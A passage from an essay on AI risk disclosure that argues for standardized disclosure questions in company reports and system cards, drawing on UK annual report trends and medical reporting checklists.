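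The British annual reports give the objection some support. Between 2023 and 2025 the share of reports mentioning AI risk more than quadrupled, but only about a tenth of those mentions were substantive in each year. Much of the growth was ritual, though substantive disclosure also more than tripled, from 1.2 to 4.3 per cent of all reports. Nobody had prescribed the wording, so the reports show only what happens when a topic becomes expected.

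It is best to standardize the questions a claim must answer and let writers choose the wording. "Our systems may not perform as expected" fits any company in any year. "Refused 999 of 1,000 requests, tested by our own staff on version 4.1" becomes false if another company copies it or the same company reuses it for version 4.2. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that audits keep lasting goals while their practices change with AI.

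Oh points to medicine, where the CONSORT checklist requires researchers to disclose how they ran a trial, and the GRADE framework rates the quality of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. Oh credits both with improving practice without requiring new experiments. A fixed set of questions also makes gaps visible, because a buyer comparing five products will notice the one that leaves "who tested" blank.

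None of this stops a company from lying, as BF Borgers did in perfectly standard language. That takes somebody with access to the records.

An honest company can easily check whether its wording has become a formality. It can show the system card entry to 20 customers and ask them whether the assistant would refuse a harmful request in Welsh. The right answer is that nobody knows. If most of the customers say yes, the entry needs rewriting, even if no part is missing.
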